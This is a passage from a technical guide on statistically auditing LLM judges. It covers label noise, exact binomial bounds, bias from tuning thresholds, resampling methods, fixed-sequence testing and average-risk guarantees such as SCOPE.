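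Disagreement gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the items. The 5.7% pairwise disagreement in the first row implies an error rate of about 3% per person, as in the example at the start of this section. Maiorano's 16.7% implies about 9%. These rates could be too low, because two people who misread an item in the same way don't disagree. The FDA likewise notes that two medical tests can agree and both be wrong.

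Agreement between human annotators also varies by task. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the share of items on which at least four annotators chose the same label ranged from 44.8% to 89.9% across six tasks. Once an evaluator agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, further comparison with one person's labels can't show whether the evaluator is right. This is the case in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, where the two reviewers agreed on 763 of 852 items (89.6%) and a single judge verdict agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time.

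### More items or second labels

An auditor with a fixed budget can label many items once or fewer items several times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved that labelling each item once is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, if the budget is large enough. A numerical search over more than four billion parameter values found no exception for smaller budgets. The result can fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier, if majority voting improves the labels in a way that favours the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

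That result is about which of two classifiers is better, so it is relevant to choosing between two settings by overall accuracy. Measuring how often an evaluator is wrong is a different problem, because labeling more items doesn't remove the excess caused by label errors. The table uses the first example, in which 1% of passes are truly bad and people wrongly fail 3% of good outputs. It assumes that different people's mistakes are independent.

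| Use of 300 labels | Passes checked | Share shown on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 300 | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| Three labels each, majority decides | 100 | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| One label each, two more on every apparent false pass | about 278 | 1.2% | 0.6 |

Taking the majority of three labels per item removes most of the excess without making the estimate less precise. Checking only the apparent false passes does even better. The benefit is smaller if some items mislead nearly everyone, because the majority label on those items is then wrong too.

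The third design works here only because no labeller in the example passes a bad output. If the first labeller does miss bad outputs, the design is biased, because rechecking only the apparent false passes can remove some but can't find the ones that were missed. Suppose 15 of the 300 outputs the evaluator passed are bad. The first labeller catches 10 of them, misses 5 and wrongly fails 9 good outputs, so the audit shows 19 false passes, or 6.3%. A perfect second check of those 19 leaves 10, or 3.3%, although the true share is 5%.

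The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too, a design the FDA describes for medical tests. Rechecking 56 of the other 281 passes would find about one of the five missed items. That item would have a sampling weight of about 5, which brings the expected total back to 15. The estimate is less precise because it depends on one or two heavily weighted items, but no longer biased towards the evaluator.

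If expert labels are expensive, cheaper labellers can supply some of the labels. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical model that combines both kinds of label. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone.

### Blind labelling and adjudication

Second labels are useful only if they are independent. In *SLR-Eval*, each reviewer worked from the same rubric and anonymised output as the judge, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the other reviewer's labels. A labeller who knows that the evaluator passed an item may look less carefully for faults. That raises v for the items where false passes occur, so the evaluator looks better than it is. Hiding the name of the AI system also matters, because a labeller may be more lenient with a system they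 expect to do good work. Rostane's account of the audit doesn't mention blinding.

When blind labels differ, a vote or a discussion can settle the final label. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, had at least two people label each of 300 answers and used a third to break ties. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), three annotators discussed every item they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. A vote keeps the judgments independent, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three people share. Discussion can correct one if someone points out a detail the others missed, although a confident annotator may also sway the others. With either method, the annotators should finish before they see the evaluator's verdicts. Items still disputed after discussion are good candidates for the "undecidable" label.

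The auditor should keep each annotator's original labels after adjudication. The auditor can then run the threshold search separately on each annotator's labels, with no further human labelling. If two annotators' labels produce different thresholds, the choice of threshold depends on who did the labelling.

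## How much a few hundred labels can show

Even with perfect human labels, a small audit is compatible with a wide range of true error rates. If an evaluator's true false-pass share is 3%, about one in six audits with 60 passes will contain no false passes. This uncertainty is easiest to calculate when the threshold is fixed before anyone sees the labels. Choosing the threshold using the same labels also adds bias.

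### A threshold fixed in advance

The standard tool is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If people fail k of the n audited passes, the 95% upper confidence bound U is the share at which k or fewer false passes would turn up in only 5% of audits:

Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05, with the sum from i = 0 to k.

Software can compute U as the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. With no false passes, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)^n, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 60 passes, U is 4.9% if none are false and 7.7% if one is.

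When there are no errors, the rule of three approximates U as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 passes, this gives 5%.

In the example audit, the observed false-pass shares are 4.8% at τ = 0.3, 2.8% at τ = 0.5 and 1.7% at τ = 0.7. If each threshold had been the only one considered, the upper bounds on the true shares would be 10.6%, 8.5% and 7.7%. All three observed shares are within a 5% limit, but the audit doesn't establish that the true share is within it at any of the thresholds.

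Many evaluation reports use a normal approximation instead, adding a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this for small samples. If the sample contains no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, fail in the same way because resampling 60 correct passes always gives 60 correct passes. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

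Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. For 60 passes without an error, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are 4.3% (Wilson), 4.8% (Bayesian) and 4.9% (exact), so the choice matters little here. The exact bound is still safer for a guarantee. If 4.4% of an evaluator's passes were false, almost 7% of audits of 60 passes would find no error, and the Wilson bound would be too low in each of them. It also matters whether the software returns a two-sided interval. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 6.0% here, because it allows a 2.5% error on each side.

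All these formulas assume that the audited passes are independent and count equally, so they don't apply directly to an audit with unequal sampling weights or several images from one prompt. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

### Planning the number of labels

The same formula gives the number of audited passes needed to bring the 95% bound below a chosen limit:

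| Limit on the false-pass share | No false pass found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Planning for the smallest number in each row is risky, because a single false pass makes the audit fail. If the evaluator's true share of false passes is only a fifth of the limit, the smallest audit has about a 55% chance of success. The chance rises to 76% if the auditor uses the middle column and accepts up to one false pass, and to 87% with the right-hand column and up to two.

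The auditor has to choose the plan before labelling. Someone might label 59 passes, find one false pass, and then continue to 93 in the hope of finding no more. An evaluator whose true share of false passes is exactly 5% would succeed 7.5% of the time under this scheme, instead of the intended 5%.

Labelling mistakes make a strict limit much harder to meet. If labellers wrongly fail 3% of good outputs, a perfect evaluator has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting through 299 passes with no apparent error. Such an audit therefore needs second labels.

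*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* reports that there is very little guidance on how much human review to keep when validating a benchmark. It proposes choosing the numbers of human and automatic ratings together, so that a study has a stated chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

### Confident passes, not audited items

In these calculations, n counts only audited passes with a confidence of at least τ, not fails or undecided items. The example audit has 200 labels but only 60 confident passes at τ = 0.7. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,000 labels to get the 299 confident passes needed for a 1% limit. Sampling only confident passes would reduce this to 299 labels but would give no information about false fails.

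A stricter threshold leaves fewer passes, so its observed share of false passes can be lower even though there is less evidence behind it. Suppose τ = 0.8 left 30 passes in the example audit, none of them false. The observed share would fall from 1.7% to zero, but the upper bound would rise from 7.7% to 9.5%. The composite objective J uses the observed share, so the change would improve J.

Sometimes there aren't enough passes to label. After tuning, Rostane's checker passed only 94 of the 800 images from the prompt-only generator. Labelling all 94 would give the exact false-pass share for those images. For new images from the same generator, the upper bound on that share would still be 3.1% even if all 94 passes were correct.

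When an audit finds no false passes, the bound on the false-pass share depends on how many items the judge passed, not on how many people labelled. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, the judge made no false passes on 292 human-labelled repairs, using a default threshold of 0.5 rather than a tuned one. It passed 117 of the repairs and failed 175, 111 of them correctly and 64 wrongly. With no error in 117 passes, the bound on the false-pass share is 2.5%. Applying the rule of three to all 292 repairs would wrongly put it at about 1%. The bound on the false-positive rate is 2.7%, because it is based on the 111 repairs that people had failed.

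Even the 2.5% bound is probably too low. Each labelled item is one tool's repair of one conflict, and the data include up to five tools per conflict, so the 117 passes could come from as few as 24 conflicts. Repairs of the same conflict may be similar, in which case the judge would tend to be right or wrong about all of them. If the 117 passes gave only as much information as 60 independent ones, the bound would be 4.9%.

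The bound also applies only to repairs by those tools, and the result did not carry over to repairs by two language models. The judge later graded 132 repairs by the models, and the published counts imply that it accepted at most 85. A rule-based check found that five of the 132 were not valid code, and the judge had accepted four of those five. Counting these four as false passes gives at least 4.7% of the accepted repairs, well above 2.5%. The judge was given only the conflicting passage, not the whole file, so some of the faults may not have been detectable from what it was given.

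### Why the winning setting looks too good

Choosing a threshold means comparing several observed scores, each of which includes some luck. The search favours settings whose luck was good, so the winner's observed score is better on average than its true score. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) states this as an inequality. If m₁, …, mₙ are the measured losses of n settings, then

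bias = min{E(m₁), …, E(mₙ)} − E(min{m₁, …, mₙ}) ≥ 0,

where E stands for the average over many samples. The average of the lowest measured loss is never higher than the lowest of the average losses.

The bias can be large when the settings are about equally good. If 12 settings each have a true false-pass share of 3% and their own 60 audited passes, each has a 16% chance of showing no false passes, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will show none. Picking that setting and reporting 0% would understate its true share of 3%. Real settings share most of their items, so their sampling errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias also shrinks when one setting is so much better than the others that it is chosen almost every time. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes software for training scientific prediction models, notes that the bias is largest when the sample is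 small and the search has many options.

J is especially exposed to this in a small audit because it moves in large steps. Rostane notes that the risk-coverage curve has steps, since coverage changes only when τ crosses the confidence score of an audited item. Changing a single human label can also shift J sharply. At τ = 0.7 in the example audit, J is 0.517, with one false pass among 60. Had the annotator passed that item, J would be 10 · 0/60 + 2 · 1/80 + 0.5 · 120/200 = 0.325. This one change would take the evaluator from slightly worse than abstaining on everything, which scores 0.5, to much better.

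That label changes the score a lot but doesn't affect the choice of threshold, because all three thresholds pass the item, so relabelling it lowers J at each of them and leaves their order the same. The choice between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7 depends on the items whose status differs between the two, which are only 20 of the 200 audited. These are 12 passes, one of them false, and 8 fails, two of them false. A two-sided 95% interval for the false-pass share among those 12 passes runs from 0.2% to 38%.

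With costs of 10 for a false pass, 2 for a false fail and 0.5 for an abstention, the average cost per item is 0.38 at τ = 0.5 and 0.36 at τ = 0.7. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 9.5 for the false pass and 1.5 for each of the two false fails, and saves 0.5 on each of the 17 correct verdicts. Averaged over 200 items, the difference is 0.02, which is less than half its standard error of about 0.05, calculated from the per-item differences in cost. A difference this small would reach two standard errors only with about 5,000 labels.

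Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, report a comparison of this kind from a working system. Their program merges instruction files for AI agents, and a language model looks for pairs of instructions that are incompatible. If its confidence in a classification is below a threshold, a second prompt re-examines the pair. People labelled 300 pairs, 60 of them as incompatible. A higher threshold here means more re-examination, not more abstention:

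| Threshold | Incompatible pairs found (of 60) | Compatible pairs wrongly flagged | F1 | Pairs re-examined (of 1,184) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49 | 10 | 0.824 | 232 |
| 0.65 | 50 | 9 | 0.840 | 412 |
| 0.80 | 49 | 8 | 0.838 | 726 |

The system uses a threshold of 0.65, which has the highest F1. If the 0.80 threshold had caught one more incompatible pair, its F1 would have been 0.847, the highest of all. The only net change from 0.50 to 0.80 is two fewer wrong flags. If only those two pairs changed and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve by chance one time in four.

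The audit therefore supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that performance is fairly stable over this range, but it can't identify the best threshold. The amount of re-examination rises threefold across the table, and measuring it requires no human labels. When the error rates are this close, the amount of re-examination is a better basis for choosing a threshold than a difference in the third decimal place of F1.

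### What happened when researchers repeated the search

The size of the bias is hard to measure from a single audit because the true error rates are unknown. Medical researchers have measured it by treating a very large dataset as the whole population and drawing small studies from it. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using data from 100 studies with 44,503 people, 4,541 of whom had major depression. The questionnaire gives each person a score, and those at or above a cutoff count as positive.

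In the full dataset, the best cutoff was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. "Best" here means the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes, found the best cutoff in every sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with the true accuracy of a cutoff of 8:

| People per sample | Sensitivity overstated, tuned cutoff (points) | Sensitivity overstated, preset cutoff of 8 (points) |
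|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

Estimates from the small samples were right on average for the preset cutoff, although they varied from sample to sample. For the tuned cutoff, they were too optimistic at every sample size, but the apparent specificity stayed within one point of the true value.

The difference between the two measures comes partly from the number of cases. About one person in ten had depression, so a sample of 200 contained about 20 cases for measuring sensitivity and 180 people without depression for measuring specificity. Similarly, when most outputs are good, a sample contains few bad ones, so the number of labels in the rarer group matters more than the total.

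The chosen cutoff varied even more than the accuracy. In samples of 100 people, it ranged from 2 to 21. It was 8 in only 17% of those samples, and 7, 8 or 9 in 45%. In samples of 1,000, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, but the cutoff was 8 in only 33% of samples, and 7, 8 or 9 in 79%.

This variation can look like a real difference between populations. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires with a median sample of 194 people, about the size of Rostane's audit. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampling produced similar disagreement within a single population. A team that tunes an evaluator separately for each AI system and gets different thresholds should consider sampling variation before looking for causes in the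 systems.

The figures don't transfer directly to J. The questionnaire has more possible cutoffs than Rostane's grid has values of τ, so chance can affect the choice of cutoff more. But J puts a weight of 10 on a rate that may depend on one or two items, whereas the questionnaire study weighted its two rates equally. The bias has the same direction in both cases.

Performance can be stable even when the chosen threshold is not. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a blood analyser's index for a viral disease in cats, repeated its cutoff search on 3,000 resamples of the data. The middle 95% of the chosen cutoffs ran from 3.62 to 17.42. Yet in the original data, the best cutoff found by the search, 6.30, and the preset one, 7.54, had identical sensitivity and specificity. Where performance is flat over a range of cutoffs, it makes little difference which one the search returns, as long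 as nobody presents that value as a finding.

### Holding back labels or correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to tune on one part of the audit and test on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a language-model judge on data completely separate from the human labels used later to correct its scores. If the judge then agrees too poorly with people, the guide advises improving it and checking it again on a held-out set, never on the study data.

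Splitting the example audit in half would leave only about 30 confident passes at τ = 0.7 for testing. If none were false, the bound would be 9.5%, compared with 4.9% for 60. The search would also be less reliable, because it would use only 100 labels.

Alternatively, the auditor can keep all the labels in one set and make the bound stricter. If the search covers m settings, the auditor calculates each bound at an error probability of 0.05/m instead of 0.05. The chance that any of the m bounds is too low is then at most 5%, so the bound for the chosen setting is valid however the search chose it. Rostane's 36 settings probably amount to 12 different ones. With 12 settings and no false pass among 60, the bound is 1 − (0.05/12)^(1/60) = 8.7%.

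| How the threshold was chosen | Passes in the test | Bound with no false pass | Bound with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Best of 3, corrected | 60 | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| Best of 12, corrected | 60 | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Best of 36, corrected | 60 | 10.4% | 13.8% |
| Search on one half, test on the other | 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |

When a test finds no errors, halving the number of passes loosens the bound exactly as much as correcting for 20 settings, because 0.05² = 0.05/20. Correcting therefore gives a tighter bound than splitting in half if the grid has fewer than 20 settings, and a looser one if it has more. The correction is often too strict, since neighbouring settings share most of their items. Testing the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand can avoid much of the penalty.

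The correction works only if the auditor can count the settings. If the developers also read the labelled errors and rewrote the judge's prompt several times, m is unknown, and only new or held-out labels give a valid bound.

Trying fewer settings reduces both the bias and the correction needed. Showing that fewer than 1% of passes are false takes 299 passes with no false ones for a single setting, and 546 for the best of 12. Settings that give the same verdict on every item count as one. Settings removed after their scores have been seen still count, because the search has already used them.

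### Reusing every label

Cross-validation avoids giving up half the labels. *RobustModelMaker* explains nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop selects the settings and an outer loop tests the result on data not used in the selection. A threshold search trains no model, so it can use a simpler version. The auditor divides the 200 items into five groups of 40, runs the search on four groups, applies the chosen threshold to the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. Each item then has a verdict from a threshold chosen without using its label.

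The auditor should add up the counts from all five groups before calculating J, because a single group would have only about 12 confident passes, and one false pass would add 0.83 to that group's J through the false-pass share alone. The five searches may select different thresholds, so the result estimates how well the search procedure performs rather than how good any one threshold is, and the exact bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

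Another approach is to bootstrap the whole search:

1. Draw 200 items from the audit at random, with replacement.
2. Run the full search on them and note the winning threshold.
3. Measure its error on the items that were not drawn, usually about 73 of them.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* proposes essentially this procedure for choosing between trained models. The procedure takes little computation because it reuses existing predictions, and it also shows how often each threshold is chosen. In the example audit, the only false pass at τ = 0.7 would be missing from 37% of the resamples, so J at that threshold would often be far below its value in the full audit.

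The threshold search has to be repeated in every bootstrap resample. *Predicting red breast syndrome after ADM-assisted breast reconstruction*, a study of a surgical complication, ran 2,000 resamples on a score whose cutoffs came from the full dataset. The estimated optimism was close to zero, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully account for the optimism from selecting the cutoffs, and calls them provisional. An auditor who resamples only the items and keeps the threshold τ fixed at 0.7 would get the same false reassurance.

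Tests on small datasets favour reusing the labels over a single split. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* used two clinical datasets to compare several methods of estimating how well a model ranks patients. Splitting the sample gave larger errors than any other method on both datasets and biased estimates on one. Bootstrapping and ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times were both unbiased. In simulations with few cases per variable, bootstrapping had smaller errors than cross-validation but tended to overestimate performance.

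A false-pass share near zero is a harder target than the average ranking in those tests. Neither method can reveal a kind of false pass that is absent from the audit, and neither gives a guarantee as simple as the exact bound. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* sensibly argues that researchers who can use cross-validation have no reason to hold out data while they are still selecting variables, but that they need a separate validation set afterwards for unbiased final figures.

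That final set can be small for an evaluator, because once the threshold is fixed, the auditor can draw all the new items from the evaluator's confident passes. Labelling 59 of these without finding an error brings the bound below 5%, and labelling 149 without an error brings it below 2%. This is usually a better use of extra money than enlarging the original audit, where many of the new labels would go to fails and undecided items.

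### Flexible tuning needs more labels

A search can also go wrong by fitting too many quantities at once. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, studied this for panels of up to seven language models. They used human labels to fit a calibrator, a rule that turns the judges' verdicts into one calibrated prediction. The simpler calibrators averaged the verdicts or gave each judge a weight. The most flexible one was a table with a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. Six judges with two possible verdicts each produce 64 combinations, which leaves many cells with few labels or none.

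They compared the two approaches in 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler calibrators had a lower squared error in 16 of the 20, and in 11 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. This may not hold for other datasets. In artificial data where the right answer depended on the joint pattern of six judges, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew and no pattern was left without a label.

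A single evaluator can also have a separate threshold for each type of task or each system. If the 60 confident passes in the example audit were spread evenly over four types of task, each threshold would be based on 15 passes. Even with no false passes, the bound for each would be 18%. Separate thresholds are worthwhile only if the evaluator's confidence scores mean very different things in different groups and the audit is large enough to show it.

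Zhu and colleagues also show that choosing from |C| candidates using n_V validation labels adds a loss that grows at most in proportion to √(log |C| / n_V). Cutting a grid from 36 settings to 3 reduces this term by about 45%, and quadrupling the labels halves it. The result requires a loss with a fixed maximum for each item, so it suits a per-item loss better than J, which divides by the number of passes.

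By default, they suggest using a quarter of the labels to propose panels, half to fit the calibrators and a quarter to choose between them. With only a few dozen labels, they start from a standard choice for the type of task and depart from it only if the improvement exceeds a margin of about one standard error. In the example audit, moving from τ = 0.5 to τ = 0.7 gives an improvement of 0.02 per item with a standard error of 0.05, so a team already using 0.5 would have no reason to change.

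## Bounding the error instead of weighting it

The main alternative to minimising J is to set a limit, α, on the error rate and decide as many items as possible within it. The observed error rate may be below the true one by chance, so choosing the loosest threshold whose observed rate is within α does not ensure that the true rate is too. More careful methods require a margin between the observed rate and α, and differ in its size and in what they guarantee.

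### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which they take from a 1991 paper by Peter Bauer on clinical trials. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at any labels, choose α, an error probability δ and a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the decided items and the errors among them, and compute the exact upper confidence bound on the risk at confidence 1 − δ.
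3. If the bound is at most α, certify the threshold and move on to the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds α, and use the last one certified.

In the example audit, with α = 10% and δ = 5%, τ = 0.7 gives 2 errors in 80 decided items. The bound is 7.7%, so the threshold passes. At τ = 0.5 there are 5 errors in 100, and the bound is 10.2%, just above α, so the threshold fails. Testing stops before τ = 0.3, and the evaluator uses τ = 0.7, with 40% coverage. At 90% confidence, the level in Jung and colleagues' experiments, the bound at τ = 0.5 would be 9.1%, so that threshold would pass too.

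Each test uses the whole of δ, however long the list is. If some thresholds on the list have a true risk above α, the procedure cannot select any of them without wrongly certifying the strictest of them, which has a probability of at most δ. Dividing δ among 12 thresholds instead would raise the number of error-free items needed for a 10% limit from 29 to 53.

If the first threshold on the list leaves only 10 decided items, it fails, because even 10 correct verdicts can't bring the bound below 10%. An auditor who then skips ahead to the first threshold that passes loses the protection of the fixed order. The auditor can safely use the confidence scores, which require no labels, to choose a starting threshold that leaves enough decided items.

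### How often the bound held

Jung and colleagues' main test asked judges to pick the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They drew 500 labelled items for tuning, measured agreement on the rest, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Their method used a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B went first, GPT-3.5 took the items it left undecided, and GPT-4 took what remained. Each judge's test used a third of δ, so the guarantee covered the whole cascade.

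| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with τ = 0.9, no tuning | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 tuned to the observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Tuning to the observed error should succeed about half the time, because the search stops where the observed rate just meets the limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above that limit as below it. On two other datasets, with targets of 85% and 80%, the cascade succeeded in 91.0% and 90.2% of splits, compared with 54.4% and 56.5% for GPT-4 tuned to the observed error.

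These models are now old, but the statistical contrast doesn't depend on how good the judges are. The similar coverage is less informative because the cascade could use three judges and the other methods only one, so the table doesn't show how much coverage GPT-4 alone would lose under the bound.

Some of the lost coverage came from items that people also find hard. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of a sample of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on items the cascade decided, compared with 81.5% on items it left undecided.

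A more recent test gives a less favourable picture. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran fixed-sequence testing on newer open models, again with 500 items for tuning and a nominal success rate of 90%. The target was 85% agreement. They compared the confidence score from *Trust or Escalate*, which simulates several annotators, with one from a small neural network that they trained to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. These are the success rates for a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B:

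| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Trained score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR summaries | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |

With a second cascade, no method exceeded 82.1% on any dataset. The trained score did better throughout, but it used about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, far more than a small audit provides.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. Such scores do reduce coverage, because a cluster of errors among the most confident items stops the sequence early. However, they can't alone explain a success rate of 47%, because the argument for the fixed order holds whatever the pattern of risks. With the judge's raw probability as the confidence score, the same cascade decided 58.6% of items on HH-RLHF but met the target in none of the 1,000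 splits. A valid test should not produce that result on random splits. The tuning and test items may have differed, or the sequence may not have followed a fixed order from the start. Chance variation in the test items could also explain smaller shortfalls. A team with enough labels can check its own procedure by splitting the labels repeatedly and counting how often the limit holds.

### A guarantee on average

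Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a smaller margin. Their method, also called SCOPE, selects the loosest threshold that satisfies

Σ Sᵢ · (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1,

where the sum is over the audited items, Sᵢ is 1 if the evaluator decides item i and 0 if it abstains, and Eᵢ is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. With α = 10%, each correct verdict lowers the sum by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9. The condition amounts to

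errors ≤ α · (decided items) − 1.

The −1 accounts for the next item, which can add at most 1 − α to the total. Because 1 − α is less than 1, the total stays below zero even if the verdict on that item is wrong.

In the example audit, the sum is −6 at τ = 0.7, −5 at τ = 0.5 and −4 at τ = 0.3. All three thresholds qualify, and SCOPE selects τ = 0.3 with 60% coverage. Fixed-sequence testing at 95% confidence allowed only 40% coverage.

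Fixed-sequence testing guarantees that at most 5% of audits will lead to a threshold with a true risk above α. SCOPE guarantees that the risk is at most α on average over all possible audits, weighted by the number of items each audit leads the evaluator to decide. With α at 10%, SCOPE's guarantee would hold if half of the audits led to a true risk of 5% and half to 15%, at equal coverage, because the average would be 10%. Half of the users would still have an evaluator that exceeds their limit.

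Suppose the true risk at τ = 0.3 were 11%. With 120 decided items, SCOPE's condition allows up to 11 errors, so it would accept this threshold in about 32% of audits. The 95% bound allows only 6 errors and would accept it in about 2%. A company that tunes judges for hundreds of tasks and cares about the total number of errors could reasonably accept a guarantee that holds only on average. The 95% bound is more useful to someone with one audit and one evaluator.

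SCOPE's experiments compared the method with tuning the threshold to the observed error. They covered four judges on three datasets, with 1,000 labelled items for tuning and a risk limit of 10%. Over 1,000 splits, SCOPE's average risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations. The simpler method's average risk exceeded 10% in all 12, usually by 0.1 to 0.3 points but by 2.4 points in the worst case. Because SCOPE's average was so close to the limit, its risk may still have exceeded 10% on many individual splits.

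The coverage results are harder to interpret. With the smallest judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, SCOPE decided 24.6% of the items and the simpler tuning decided 10.2%. But SCOPE also used a better confidence score, computed by asking the judge about each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results, while the simpler tuning used the judge's ordinary probability. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the threshold rule.

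### Where the average can fail

The proof of SCOPE's guarantee assumes that, at the selected threshold, a new item adds as much to the sum, in expectation, as the average over the audited items and the new item together. But the search chose that threshold to fit the audited items, without using the new item.

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator is wrong on 12% of items at every level of confidence and α is 10%, so no threshold is acceptable. SCOPE's condition is satisfied whenever the ten most confident audited items all have correct verdicts, which happens in 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, of audits. Whenever the evaluator then decides any items, it is wrong on 12% of them, so the average error rate is also 12%. Fixed-sequence testing that starts with the 29 most confident items would wrongly accept a threshold in about 2.5% of audits.

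Angelopoulos (2026) explains in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that average guarantees of this kind hold if tightening the threshold can never increase an item's contribution to the sum. Here it can, because withholding a correct verdict removes a −0.1. Angelopoulos proves a weaker guarantee for classifiers that abstain, with an extra term that depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one item is left out. In an audit of 200 items with α = 10%, each place loosens the guarantee by about 0.9 points of error averaged over all items, or 1.5 points among the decided ones at 60% coverage. The threshold moves little if the score ranks items well, and a lot if the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking.

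Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same sum but claim only that the error approaches the limit as the number of labels grows. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits the search to a finite grid and shows that the possible excess over α grows with the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks as the audit grows. With a good score and 1,000 labels, the excess can be negligible, as SCOPE's own results suggest. With 200 labels and a mediocre score, it is safer to treat SCOPE's condition as a rule of thumb.

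### A second look with its own threshold

Both methods so far discard undecided items. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues give the judge a second attempt. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it reads three web search results and tries again, and it abstains only if its uncertainty is then above a second threshold. The upper bound applies to the accepted verdicts from both attempts combined.

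The gains are large for judges with little knowledge of the questions. At a limit of 20%, the second attempt raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, and another's from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. A judge that already decided 87% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA gained 13 points. The search results account for only part of the improvement. For one judge at the same limit, coverage on HotpotQA was 5% with the first attempt alone and 74% with both. It was 57% when the second attempt's prompt contained no search results. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%.

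A second threshold also makes the search much larger. Badshah and colleagues tried every pair of uncertainty values observed among 1,000 labelled items, up to a million pairs, and selected the pair with the highest coverage among those whose bound was within the limit. The bound holds for any pair fixed in advance, but not for the winner of such a search. An appendix gives a valid version that divides δ by the number of pairs, and compares coverage for one judge:

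| Dataset | Limit 10%: uncorrected | Limit 10%: corrected | Limit 20%: uncorrected | Limit 20%: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

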